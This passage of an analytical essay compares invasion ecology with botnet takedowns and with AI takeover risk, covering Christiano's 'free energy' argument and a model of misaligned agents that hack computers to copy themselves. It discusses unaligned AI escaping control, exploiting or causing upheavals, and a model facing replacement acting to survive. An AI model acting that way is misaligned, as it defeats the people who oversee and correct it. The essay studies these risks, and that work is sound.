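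When seed was sown into the plots, some native seedlings survived even under heavy grass, and more survived where the grasses were gone. Some natives were therefore scarce partly because their seed did not arrive. MacDougall and Turkington conclude that the grasses are mainly passengers, but stress that they also suppress many species. The grasses even helped the savannah by holding back woody plants that would otherwise turn it into woodland.

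Weeding out the dominant grasses was a large disturbance to the resident plants. It increased light and bare soil but left soil moisture and nitrogen unchanged, so it created a surplus of only some resources. The sown seedlings could use this surplus, but few other newcomers did. Similarly, mowing and burning at the Sedgwick Reserve had no effect on native plants until someone sowed them.

One argument for the passenger model seems weak. It is that competition for the same resources should harm similar species most, yet the plants that gained most from removal were those least like the grasses. But the treatments mainly made more light available, and tall grass can shade a short herb however different their roots and leaves are. The number of species that failed to respond is also hard to interpret, because 43 others did benefit.

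Didham and co-authors accept the passenger model as the better fit to most of the data, but they regard pure drivers and pure passengers as extremes, with habitat change and invaders acting together in the cases between. They cite Petren and Case's work in Hawaii, in which an invasive gecko (*Hemidactylus frenatus*) outcompeted a native one only where human changes to the habitat had concentrated the insects that both eat. An invader may also finish a decline that something else began. Gurevitch and Padilla made this point about North America's native freshwater mussels, which were disappearing before the invasive zebra mussel arrived.

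The commentary also questions removal experiments, which could wrongly class an invader as a passenger if it has changed a place so thoroughly that pulling it up does not bring the natives back. For example, if someone weeded cheatgrass from a large burn, sagebrush might not return for decades for lack of nearby seed, even though repeated cheatgrass fires had helped destroy the sagebrush. In a later paper, Bauer agrees that some species seem easy to place in one category or the other, but the classification suits a species in a particular habitat better than a species as a whole.

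### Different invaders, different responses

Radford (2012), in *Fluctuating resources, disturbance and plant strategies*, argues that invaders differ substantially in their responses, whereas averages over many species rely on those responses being broadly similar. In case studies from subalpine grassland in New Zealand and dry tropical savannah in Australia, invaders responded to changes in resources and disturbance differently from the native residents. Invasive grasses, legumes and other herbs also responded differently from one another. Radford expects useful predictions to come from particular groups of invaders in particular environments, and thinks general ones will fail.

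Averaging can hide a real effect when invaders respond in opposite ways. If fertiliser doubles the cover of invading grasses and halves that of invading legumes, the two effects cancel on a logarithmic scale, and a meta-analysis that pooled them would show no effect.

Besaw, in *Disturbance, resource pulses and invasion*, likewise expects the importance of resource supply to vary with an invader's life history. Besaw found that resource pulses favoured foreign annuals by briefly shifting the balance of competition, not because the annuals grew more in response. However, two invaders with different ways of life responded similarly in the bacterial experiment that separated the effects of food and open habitat. These invaders were forms of one species in a simple environment, and they differed far less than a legume and a grass do.

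### Resistance over centuries

Most experiments on unused resources follow an opening for a few months, but Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, asked whether native communities resist an invader differently once it has lived in a region for a century or more. They combined 240 experiments, with 1,468 observations, that compared how foreign plants performed with and without native competitors or natural enemies, or among many native species and few.

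For competition and diversity, the researchers included only experiments in which the native plants were established before the foreign plants arrived. They excluded the common design in which all the plants start together, so the averages include any advantage the natives had from a head start.

Native communities reduced newcomers' performance. The average effect was −0.77, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If newcomers growing alone weigh 50 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 20 grams, an effect of this size would lower the average to about 35 grams. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores and other enemies above ground. Soil enemies had no consistent effect, perhaps because many experiments could not separate their effects from those of helpful microbes.

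Competition reduced survival less than it reduced growth, reproduction or population growth. Sheppard and colleagues note that even the most suppressive communities often fail to exclude an invader completely. A stunted plant that survives among the residents is already in place when the next gap appears, so the invasion does not depend on new seed arriving in time. Resistance was also weaker in longer studies. The median study lasted only 28 weeks, so typical experiments may overstate how well residents resist invaders.

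Diverse native communities resisted newcomers better than species-poor ones by most measures, as Elton believed. Yet Ibáñez and colleagues found no correlation between the number of native species and the size of the effect, and in Montana the more diverse grasslands were easier to invade. Levine and D'Antonio explained earlier conflicting results by arguing that resources and disturbance vary along with diversity, and their explanation may apply here too.

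The result on time is more tentative. Resistance fell with the number of years since a species' first record in the region, reached its lowest point after roughly 200 years and then rose. The curve fitted better than a straight line, but only just (*P* = 0.048), and a second test of its bend gave *P* = 0.051. By these dates, half of the species had been in the region for 140 years or less, so there are fewer observations to establish the later rise. The researchers also compared different species instead of following any one invader for centuries, and plants that people introduced 300 years ago may differ from recent arrivals in many ways.

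A mathematical model provides a possible mechanism. It describes invading plants and the native animals or microbes that attack them. With *I* invaders and *E* native enemies, the invaders' numbers change at the rate

*rI*(1 − *I*/*K*) − *aIE*

where *r* is the invaders' growth rate, *K* is the number that the habitat can support, and *a* is the rate at which each enemy attacks. The invaders increase as long as *r*(1 − *I*/*K*) is greater than *aE*. In the full model there are 30 types of invader with different values of *r*, and 30 types of enemy with different values of *a*. Fast-growing invaders take over early, which weakens resistance. The enemies that attack invaders most effectively spread more slowly, and resistance recovers as they become common.

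The details depend on the numbers the researchers chose, and the model leaves out competition for resources. The mechanism therefore differs from residents recapturing a surplus, which takes days or years and requires no evolution. If it operates in nature, an invader that persists long after its opening closes may still face growing resistance as natives adapt to it. Sheppard and colleagues cite introduced plants in New Zealand that began to suffer from the soil organisms around them 100 to 300 years after invasion.

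In 62 of the experiments, native and foreign newcomers faced the same residents, and the meta-analysis found no significant difference in resistance to the two. This is a fairer comparison of colonists than one that mixes them with damaged residents, and it supports Davis and colleagues' view that foreign and native newcomers face much the same barriers. It is also compatible with the foreign advantage in Montana, because residents may suppress both kinds of newcomer equally, while foreign annuals may still fill the ground faster once the residents are gone.

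Any of these averages could be too high if journals tend to reject studies that find no effect. Results from small experiments vary most by chance, so when only those with large effects are published, small published studies show larger effects than big ones. Sheppard and colleagues did not find this pattern when they tested for it, but they did find a hint that reported effects had shrunk over the years (*P* = 0.053), which can happen when the most striking results are published first.

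Neither check can detect a bias in what ecologists choose to study. The synthesis by Ibáñez and colleagues drew 58% of its observations from the United States. It also left out comparisons between places with and without an invader, because an absence may only mean that no seed arrived. That exclusion makes sense for studying resistance, but it removes many of the cases in which a community was open to invasion and no invader arrived.

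## What happens to hijacked devices after a botnet is shut down

Ecologists can seldom measure how much of a resource residents leave unused, but botnet operators compete for devices, which observers can at least roughly count. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, such as home routers, security cameras and television boxes, that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge. Many operators use the devices to flood a website with junk traffic until it stops working, or rent them to customers who do so.

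Botnet operators compete for a limited supply of devices with weak security. McMillan (2025), in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, reports that such a device can often belong to only one botnet at a time. The device is still there after that botnet is shut down, so it is more like a patch of ground than a dose of nitrogen, which plants use up.

People run these botnets for money. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) reports that some of the developers seem to use an AI coding tool, but no known case involves an AI that has its own goals or copies itself. These cases can show how human rivals respond when a large competitor suddenly loses its resources, but not how such an AI would behave.

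### Removing an operator or removing a weakness

Police often shut down a botnet by seizing its command servers, the computers its operators use to send instructions. The hijacked devices stop receiving instructions but keep the weakness that let the operators in. In terms of the theory of unused resources, uptake falls while supply stays the same.

Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable devices. One operator controls 70,000 of them, a second controls 20,000, and 10,000 are free. If police seize the first operator's servers, the number of free devices rises from 10,000 to 80,000. If someone instead repairs those 70,000 devices, only 30,000 vulnerable devices are left. The second operator still controls 20,000 of them, so 10,000 remain free. Both actions end the first botnet, but only the seizure creates an opening for other operators. Deleting the malware without fixing the weakness has much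 the same effect as a seizure, because another operator can infect the devices again.

### From Rapper Bot to Aisuru

On 6 August 2025, US officials searched the home of a 22-year-old man in Oregon and took control of Rapper Bot, a botnet he allegedly ran. Prosecutors said it had about 65,000 to 95,000 devices, according to CBS News' *Oregon man accused of operating powerful "Rapper Bot" blamed for massive cyberattacks*.

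Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, told McMillan that a free-for-all followed and that the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, took more than a quarter of the devices. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told the news site Krebs on Security (2025) that the remaining botnets divided up the devices. Both of their companies monitor such attacks, but neither article explains how they traced the devices or gives a figure for any botnet other than Aisuru.

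The devices were soon hijacked again. Dobbins said that even when an owner cleans one, another botnet generally takes it over within minutes of it going back online. On 1 September, less than four weeks after officials took control of Rapper Bot, the network company Cloudflare measured an attack of 11.5 trillion bits per second, a record at the time. McMillan links the attack to the Aisuru botnet.

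By October, according to Krebs on Security, Aisuru had about 300,000 devices and had outcompeted almost every other botnet of its kind. Rapper Bot's shutdown can explain only a small part of this, since a quarter of 95,000 devices is about 24,000, or 8% of Aisuru's total. Aisuru had been growing for a year by other means, allegedly including a break-in at a router maker's update server in April 2025.

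The total is uncertain. On 28 October, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Aisuru had spread to at least 700,000 devices. The lower figure refers to devices used in recent attacks, and the higher one may include every device the botnet had infected.

Aisuru was also an established competitor of Rapper Bot, so its gain resembles the expansion of surviving perennial grasses after fire kills sagebrush. The case is better evidence that established competitors quickly take up freed resources than that a late arrival can use them.

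### Four botnets at once

Kimwolf, a variant of the Aisuru botnet, grew without a rival being shut down first. Its operators found a way to reach devices inside home networks that other criminals could not reach, which a researcher quoted by CyberScoop called "an untapped population of bots", and they eventually took over more than two million unofficial Android television boxes. This was closer to a pulse of supply than to a disturbance, because the boxes became available without anyone else losing them.

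Kimwolf's advantage ended after the security firm Synthient published the weakness it exploited on 2 January 2026. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same devices.

Defenders were also attacking the command servers. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026), citing research at the network company Lumen, reports that more than 550 of the two botnets' servers lost their connections in the four months to mid-January. The security research group Unit 42 found that Kimwolf's developers responded by adding backup ways to reach the hijacked devices.

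On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted jointly against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The US warrants covered internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, so the operation cut the botnets' communications but did not fix the weaknesses in the devices in people's homes.

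Two security companies disagree about how far Aisuru recovered. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* tracks the attack commands that Aisuru's operators sent. These averaged about 1,559 a day before the takedown, stopped for roughly three weeks after it, and averaged 521 a day once the botnet returned. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* uses a public database of reported command servers. Only 9% of Aisuru's servers stayed active after the takedown, but within four months the reported total was more than double its earlier level.

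Bitsight's figures probably better show what the operators could do. Anyone can submit servers to the database, and Censys warns that more reports may not mean a larger botnet. Operators can also set up many servers without controlling more devices. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight saw 123 new server addresses as Aisuru's operators tried to restore control, but once the botnet returned, it mostly ran from one address at a time. Bitsight may have missed some commands because it also temporarily lost its connection to the network.

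Kimwolf seems to have broken up. The network equipment company Nokia took part in the takedown, and its *One year later* (2026) reports that Kimwolf was no longer active and that more than 20 competing botnets had replaced it. A typical attack used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands, but the smaller botnets together launched at least as many attacks a day. However, in June and July 2026 Bitsight recorded activity that it attributed to Kimwolf. Part of the original botnet may have survived, or one of its successors may have looked very similar.

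Some of Kimwolf's devices probably passed to these successors, but this is an inference. Nokia says the new botnets compete for the same vulnerable devices, and that most of the compromised home devices remained compromised because other attackers had installed their own means of access. It does not say how many devices moved from Kimwolf to any particular rival, whereas Menscher gave such a figure for Rapper Bot and Aisuru.

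The takedown may not have caused most of the split, either. Kimwolf spread through a weakness in the systems of residential proxy companies, which route their customers' internet traffic through other people's home connections. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Synthient's research led dozens of these companies to fix their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller pieces.

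Nokia also reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose over a year from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Much of that year came before the takedown, so the increase does not measure the recovery. Nokia, like many of the companies that publish these counts, sells protection against such attacks, and it calls its own numbers point-in-time estimates.

The supply of vulnerable devices in homes was probably growing throughout that year. According to Nokia, AI companies collect training data through home connections to get around websites' restrictions, and their demand has helped turn residential proxies into a business worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Some cheap streaming boxes are already compromised when they leave the factory. Police were meanwhile reducing the number of devices under criminal control, and both changes enlarge the opening for new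 botnets.

After the August 2025 takedown, one large rival took a substantial share of the devices, whereas after the March 2026 takedown, many small botnets spread. This resembles the sagebrush experiment, in which cheatgrass gained most where both main groups of residents were gone. But the four botnets taken down in March 2026 may not have been separate residents. Nokia found that they shared distinctive code and resources, and concluded that they were a single operation disguised as several. If so, the results may have differed mainly because a large rival was ready to expand in August 2025 and none was in March 2026.

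### Cutting devices off, cleaning them and repairing them

The Sality botnet had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003, according to CyberScoop. It had no central command server for police to seize, because infected computers passed instructions to one another. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with authorities in four countries, used false contact information to cut the computers off from each other and from their operator. The disruption, announced on 1 September, isolated more than 15,000 machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*, these machines can no longer receive new tasks.

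After the Sality botnet was disrupted, its malware remained on the infected machines. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to identify these machines and alert their owners. The botnet's operator is still at large and could try to build a new network.

There is no public evidence that a rival has taken over Sality's machines. The operation may also have freed less for rivals to take than the Rapper Bot takedown did. McMillan's point that a device belongs to one botnet at a time is about devices such as routers and cameras, whereas Sality infected computers. If a computer can carry several kinds of malware, a rival did not need to wait for Sality to lose control of it.

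In November 2026, US authorities went further and cleaned more than 100 servers infected with Gootloader, malware that they blame for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims, according to Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*. This ended the infection on those servers, but another attacker could still get in unless someone also fixed whatever had let the malware in.

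Owners of home devices often cannot make that fix. According to Censys, only the manufacturer can correct a fault in the built-in software of many of these products, and manufacturers never do so for products they no longer support. The owner's remaining option is to buy a new device.

Companies whose systems the criminals had used came closest to making a large-scale repair. The proxy companies' fixes closed a route into home networks to every operator, including Kimwolf's. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, and Google says it has fixed the weakness that let the manufacturer load malware when a customer first switched a box on. Such fixes reduce the number of vulnerable devices, but they do not necessarily remove criminals from devices they already control.

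They also have to keep pace with new devices. Censys tracked how many devices on the internet exposed the service that Kimwolf had mainly targeted. The number fell immediately after the March takedown but later returned to nearly its level of a year before. Some of these devices may not be open to attack, but the count shows no lasting fall in the supply of potential targets.

Internet providers can make infected devices less useful without repairing them. In May 2026, a Latin American provider began blocking traffic between its customers' devices and known command servers. Nokia reports that outgoing attack traffic immediately dropped by on the order of a trillion bits per second. The devices stayed infected but received no commands. As long as the provider keeps its list of servers up to date, a newcomer that takes over such a device gains as little from it as the previous operator did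 once the blocking began.

### Why entering is easier than lasting

The first three of the four conditions for a lasting invasion were easy to meet after the Rapper Bot and March 2026 takedowns. Vulnerable devices had lost their operators, rivals knew how to reach them, and many rivals were already searching for them. One of the creators of Mirai, a botnet built in 2016, published its code that year, so anyone can use it to start another. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that a new Mirai variant was already competing for devices around the time of the March takedown.

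In ecological terms, propagule pressure on these devices is extremely high. If attempts to take over an exposed device come at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance that it stays free for an hour is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. A meadow that receives a suitable seed every ten weeks may go a month without gaining an invader, but a vulnerable camera is taken over again almost at once. The outcome therefore depends more on which operator arrives first than on whether any arrives.

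Persistence is less certain, though some botnets do outlast a takedown. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes activity by the Moobot botnet after a court-authorised disruption in 2024. Aisuru, by contrast, returned at a third of its former attack rate, and Bitsight was recording no new attack commands when it published its findings. Most of the botnets that replaced Kimwolf are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. They depend on similar weaknesses in the same devices, so widespread repairs could end many of them together, while seizing more servers would mainly free devices for the remaining botnets to take over.

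## The argument that aligned AI can leave no room for a late rival

Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AI could protect computers from unaligned systems. Ideally, better defences would make computers very hard to hack. Failing that, aligned systems could take over every vulnerable machine so quickly that an unaligned system would rarely find one free, much as rival botnets leave few vulnerable devices for each other.

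### Using up free energy

Christiano's phrase "free energy" comes from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who is very pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Yudkowsky often writes about a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would use a powerful AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

Christiano thinks this idea is misguided because aligned systems can greatly reduce the danger without any one decisive act. He says they can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and consume the free energy that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

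In a comment under the post, he gave examples of the last of these. Aligned systems could take the jobs that unaligned ones would have done, make computers hard to hack, and improve military and police technology until an unaligned AI has no significant advantage. Each of these measures would deny an unaligned AI a way to grow. It could otherwise spend wages on more computing power, run copies of itself on hacked computers, or use a military advantage to take what it wanted by force.

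The argument depends on aligned systems coming first. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, so other very capable systems will already exist by the time any one system could decisively overpower humanity. He does not assume that these earlier systems will be aligned, and he thinks they could kill people themselves. He also thinks people would be very unlikely to keep control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running. His argument is therefore most reassuring about a newcomer that has to grow before it becomes dangerous.

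### Copying a rival's strategy

Even with few free opportunities, an unaligned AI might gain ground by using its resources better than others do. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers when people could match it. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is useful for many goals. People need it to be flexible because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

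Suppose that people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI, and every group could use the same strategy as the AI. On average, the groups together would end up with 99% of the influence. They might do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. Real competition is less symmetrical, and Christiano discusses ten ways his assumption could fail even if researchers solved alignment. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill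 people, and they might have no equally effective threat to make in return.

A small but lasting advantage would also erode the 99% share. If the ratio of the unaligned AI's resources to everyone else's doubled each year, it would have half the total in six to seven years. If the ratio rose by 10% a year, that would take about 48 years, giving people much longer to respond.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments that an AI that respects its user's wishes will, unlike an unaligned AI, be held back by the user's mistakes. In particular, people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as acquiring flexible influence while leaving the user in control. The AI could then use all its knowledge to decide which resources were worth having. But he accepted that people might hand their resources to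 an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Some people also care little about the distant future. Suppose people spend half of their 99% on present comforts, while the unaligned AI invests everything it has. People then invest 49.5 units against the AI's 1, and their share of long-run influence falls from 99% to 98%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss that does not change the basic competition. Dai was not sure that it would happen only once, and thought that even a single loss could be very damaging.

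### Free energy as supply minus uptake

Christiano did not base his argument on invasion ecology, and Davis and colleagues did not write about AI, so the analogy between them is not part of either theory. In this analogy, aligned systems are the residents, and supply is everything an AI could use to grow, including paid work, computing power and vulnerable machines. Uptake is the part that aligned systems already use, and free energy is what remains.

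Christiano's examples reduce an invader's chances in different ways. An aligned system that does a job increases resource uptake. Repairing a computer reduces the supply of vulnerable machines, as the proxy companies' fix did when it closed Kimwolf's route into home networks. Stronger police and armed forces can remove a newcomer even when resources are plentiful, much like the desert rodents that held back cheatgrass after a fire.

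Repairing vulnerable machines should protect better against an upheaval than occupying them would, even if both leave equally little free energy on an ordinary day. If many aligned systems stop working at once, their jobs become available, and so do any vulnerable machines they were occupying, as happens after a botnet takedown.

The strategy-stealing assumption resembles the Lotka–Volterra example in which the two species were interchangeable and the newcomer kept a small share of the places after a fire. Copying an unaligned AI's strategy would keep that AI's share at around 1% without eliminating it. The AI would then still be present at the next upheaval, like a stunted plant that survives in the turf until a gap appears.

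*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies ecology to AI more directly. It proposes assessing the risk from applications of AI with three indicators derived from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses what these could contribute to AI governance. A measure of free energy might serve a similar purpose, but it would need a common unit for jobs, vulnerable computers and military power. Ecologists have a comparable difficulty with plants that need both nitrogen and light.

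### A critical number of copies

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned AI agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. In each round the agents make one joint attempt, and their number is expected to change by

*N* × (*κ* × *p*(*N*) − *μ*)

where *N* is the number of agents, *p*(*N*) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of new agents that each existing agent adds after a success, and *μ* is the share of agents lost in each round. Losses occur when, for example, defenders detect agents or cut off their access. The population grows if the chance of success is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

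If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would depend on individual skill and not on their number. Crawley and Tanaka assume that collaboration changes this:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success for a tested group of *N*₀ agents, and *β* measures how much agents gain from working together. A small group may then die out while a large group of equally skilled agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee. In 1932, he and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

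In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to make up for its losses. With a *β* of 0.035, the population can grow only if it has more than about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see no sign that a larger population could grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their hacking ability changes.

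The model treats *κ* as constant, so computers and stolen credentials never run short. That leaves out the scarcity Christiano's argument depends on, but changing *κ* gives an idea of how much scarcity matters. Suppose aligned systems used up enough free energy that each success added a fifth fewer agents. The success rate needed would rise from 20% to 25%, and the critical number to about 2,900. If an upheaval instead distracted the defenders and reduced losses by a quarter, the rate needed would fall to 15% and the critical number to about 82.

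A temporary opening could therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose *κ* is 1, and an upheaval cuts losses from 20% of agents per round to 10%. A population of 100 would decline in normal times but grow during the upheaval. After about 20 rounds it would pass 463, large enough that it could keep growing once the defenders had recovered. If the upheaval ended after 10 rounds, the population would be about 190 and would start to fall.

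These figures are very sensitive to *β*. If *β* were ten times as large, the critical number in normal times would be only about 22. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for research, not a precise forecast, and say it does not establish whether any existing population of agents is near a threshold. The OpenAI data they cite on agents doing cybersecurity tasks cover only teams of up to 16.

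### Opportunities that aligned systems may leave

Some readers of Christiano's 2022 post doubted that aligned systems would use up all the free energy. A commenter pointed out that people might not trust an AI enough to let it secure their nuclear weapons or rapidly improve itself, even if it was aligned. An unaligned AI that had escaped human control would not need their trust.

Laws, norms and costs could also hold aligned systems back. The same commenter imagined a case in which the only good defence against destructive self-copying nanomachines was to release other nanomachines, which would harm wildlife and cross national borders. People might refuse to allow this, while an unaligned AI could release its own machines without permission.

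Other opportunities are useful only to an attacker. An aligned system would never remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, for example, so it won't take that opportunity before a rival can. The defender has to prevent the attack, which may be much harder than carrying it out. Being good at either destroying or protecting a power grid does not guarantee being good at the other.

Byrnes (2022) similarly argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs with broad, human-like abilities) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. He reasons that attack can be easier than defence and that people may not trust the good AGIs enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this, and thinks the only feasible solutions may be extreme, such as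 forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

This brings back something close to the pivotal acts that Christiano hoped to avoid. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many dangerous opportunities an attacker can use that a law-abiding defender cannot. Christiano's argument does not require aligned systems to use every opportunity. Fixing a computer's security flaw, for instance, makes the flaw useless to an intruder without giving the defender anything. But some opportunities may be impossible to remove this way, and a few could be enough for an attacker.

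Another commenter supported efforts to use up free energy, noting that a more efficient stock market would leave an unaligned AI less money to make. But they worried that an intelligent adversary would attack the weakest point. If defenders secure 99 of the 100 routes into a network, a random attack succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker that can find the remaining route succeeds every time. Closing 99% of the gaps in a meadow gives much better protection against invading plants, because their seeds land where wind or animals carry them.

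Competition among countries may not close the remaining gaps. Great powers that spy on each other have good reason to improve their computer security, but their rivalry gives them less reason to build good defences against a disease that kills everyone, because none of them wants to release one.

The commenter still worried that a sophisticated economy may be fragile. Companies that compete for the best returns in peacetime may come to depend on a few suppliers and keep little spare capacity. Such an economy would leave little free energy while it worked well but might suffer more from a disruption.

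### Permanent gaps and temporary openings

Most of these objections concern opportunities that aligned systems would never take. If the law bars them from managing nuclear weapons, the gap is the same in calm years and turbulent ones, so an unaligned AI that could use it would not need an upheaval. Such a gap is more like a way of life that no resident species has adopted than an opening left by a fire. The bacterial invader that built a mat at the surface used a gap of this kind.

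An opening in the ecological sense is temporary, so a useful test for AI is whether aligned systems would eventually take the opportunity if the rules stayed the same. They probably would if a new data centre had spare capacity or a technical fault had briefly taken many of them offline, but they would never take it if no one wanted the result.

Some lasting gaps can also widen temporarily. Distrust of AI may be a lasting gap, but an accident could make it worse for a few weeks while owners restrict or switch off their systems. The systems' uptake of resources would then fall temporarily, even though nothing had damaged them. A crisis could also raise uptake, if governments gave aligned systems more freedom to respond.

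Permanent gaps are a serious problem for Christiano's claim, but they do not show that turbulence helps a late unaligned system. The worry about a fragile economy is more relevant to that question, because a breakdown could free resources that aligned systems normally use.

### Booms and breakdowns

An upheaval that adds resources has very different results from one that disables residents. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power in total, of which aligned systems hold 99 and an unaligned system holds 1. When capacity is free, the aligned systems double their holdings every six weeks and the unaligned system doubles its own every three. The table shows how much the unaligned system would hold once all the capacity was in use again.

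| Event | Time to fill the capacity | Unaligned system's final share |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres double the total capacity | 6 weeks | 2% |
| A fault removes 90% of the aligned systems' holdings | 16 weeks | 39% |
| A fault removes 90% of everyone's holdings | 19 weeks | 9% |

In the boom, the unaligned system grows twice as fast as its rivals but gains little, because they start with much more and soon fill the new capacity. This supports the view that large incumbents capture most of any new supply. Unlike plants, they can also reserve resources that don't exist yet, for instance by signing a contract for an unbuilt data centre.

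Evidence from elsewhere partly fits this view. In the pond at Golf Lake, adding nutrients created an opening for invaders that was shorter than the one created by harming the residents with salt. Aisuru gained after the Rapper Bot takedown, which was a disturbance rather than a boom, so incumbents can also benefit from a disturbance that spares them.

The opposing view is that an upheaval could disable many aligned systems at once. If most of them are copies of a few models, or run in the same data centres, one fault could stop a large share of them. An unaligned system with a different design might escape the damage and gain as much as it does in the second row of the table. It would gain much less if the same fault affected it.

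An upheaval could also divide the people who own aligned systems. The 99 groups in the strategy-stealing example might fight each other instead of the unaligned AI. If this destroyed half of their resources and none of the AI's, the AI's share would rise only from 1% to 2%. Losses alone would therefore matter little unless the division was very destructive or lasted long enough for the AI to keep growing.

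An unaligned AI could matter more if some groups helped it. An escaped model contains knowledge that its developer's competitors might pay for, so it could trade them its services for money or computing power. It would then be taking resources that people were already using, so the amount of unused energy would be a poor measure of the danger. Davis and colleagues similarly doubted that unused resources would explain invasions by animals that take food from residents.

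The same problem arises if an AI can steal resources. A company may own a thousand computers while an intruder controls half of them. The claim that incumbents will win because they hold more resources is therefore most convincing when they control those resources securely and recover independently of one another.

### Choosing the moment

An AI might watch for an opening, or cause one by damaging a power grid or setting the owners of aligned systems against each other. Plants cannot plan their arrival, and even buried weed seeds and fire-promoting cheatgrass cannot foresee an opening. The earlier calculation of a seed's chance of arriving during an opening would be misleading for such an AI, because the AI would already be there and could use even a very short opening.

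Christiano argues, however, that training selects strongly against systems that hide their abilities, because developers keep training AI to do impressive things. This makes a long wait less plausible for a model still in training. The argument does not apply to a copy that has already escaped its developer's control.

A model that expects to be replaced may also be unable to wait for an upheaval. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that such a model, if it wanted to survive, might prefer a small chance of success now to certain defeat later. If suitable upheavals occur at random, on average once every two years, and the developer will replace the model in six months, the chance of at least one upheaval before then is about 22%. The model might therefore act in calm conditions, despite its poor chances, or try to cause an upheaval itself.

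Aligned systems and their owners can also prepare, by keeping money, spare computers and backup copies in reserve. A newcomer can't use these idle resources if they are secure. Some plants have reserves too, such as the food that many perennials store in their roots, but the simple formula of supply minus uptake subtracts only what residents are using at the time. Applied to AI, the formula would overstate the free energy unless secure reserves were also subtracted.

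Reserves also shorten recovery. Suppose aligned systems use 80 units of computing power, keep another 15 in reserve, and lose 40 of the 80 in an attack. They would have to double the remaining 40 to get back to 80, but adding the reserve would let them start from 55 and recover in about half the time.

This is in some tension with Christiano's proposal. If aligned systems use every available resource, they leave less for a rival in normal conditions, but they also have less to restart with after a breakdown. Keeping a reserve helps with recovery only if its owners protect it, because an idle computer that an intruder can reach is also free energy that a rival could use.

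## Events of 2025 and 2026 tested as possible openings

The four conditions for a lasting invasion (unused resources, access to them, timely arrival and persistence) would also apply to a late-arriving unaligned AI system. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies added computing power very quickly, and the cost of a given level of AI performance fell. Two leading models went offline for 18 days, and OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models. Software makers disclosed an unusually large number of security flaws, and some AI agents went beyond their instructions on other organisations' computers.

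These events are only a rough test. The residents are the leading companies' models, and the incidents at OpenAI show that such models are not reliably aligned. Most of the newcomers are products people sell or tools people control, so they are limited as evidence in the same way as the botnets.

### New and idle computing power

Computing power for AI is growing fast enough to resemble a large resource pulse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Our latest work* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips called TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

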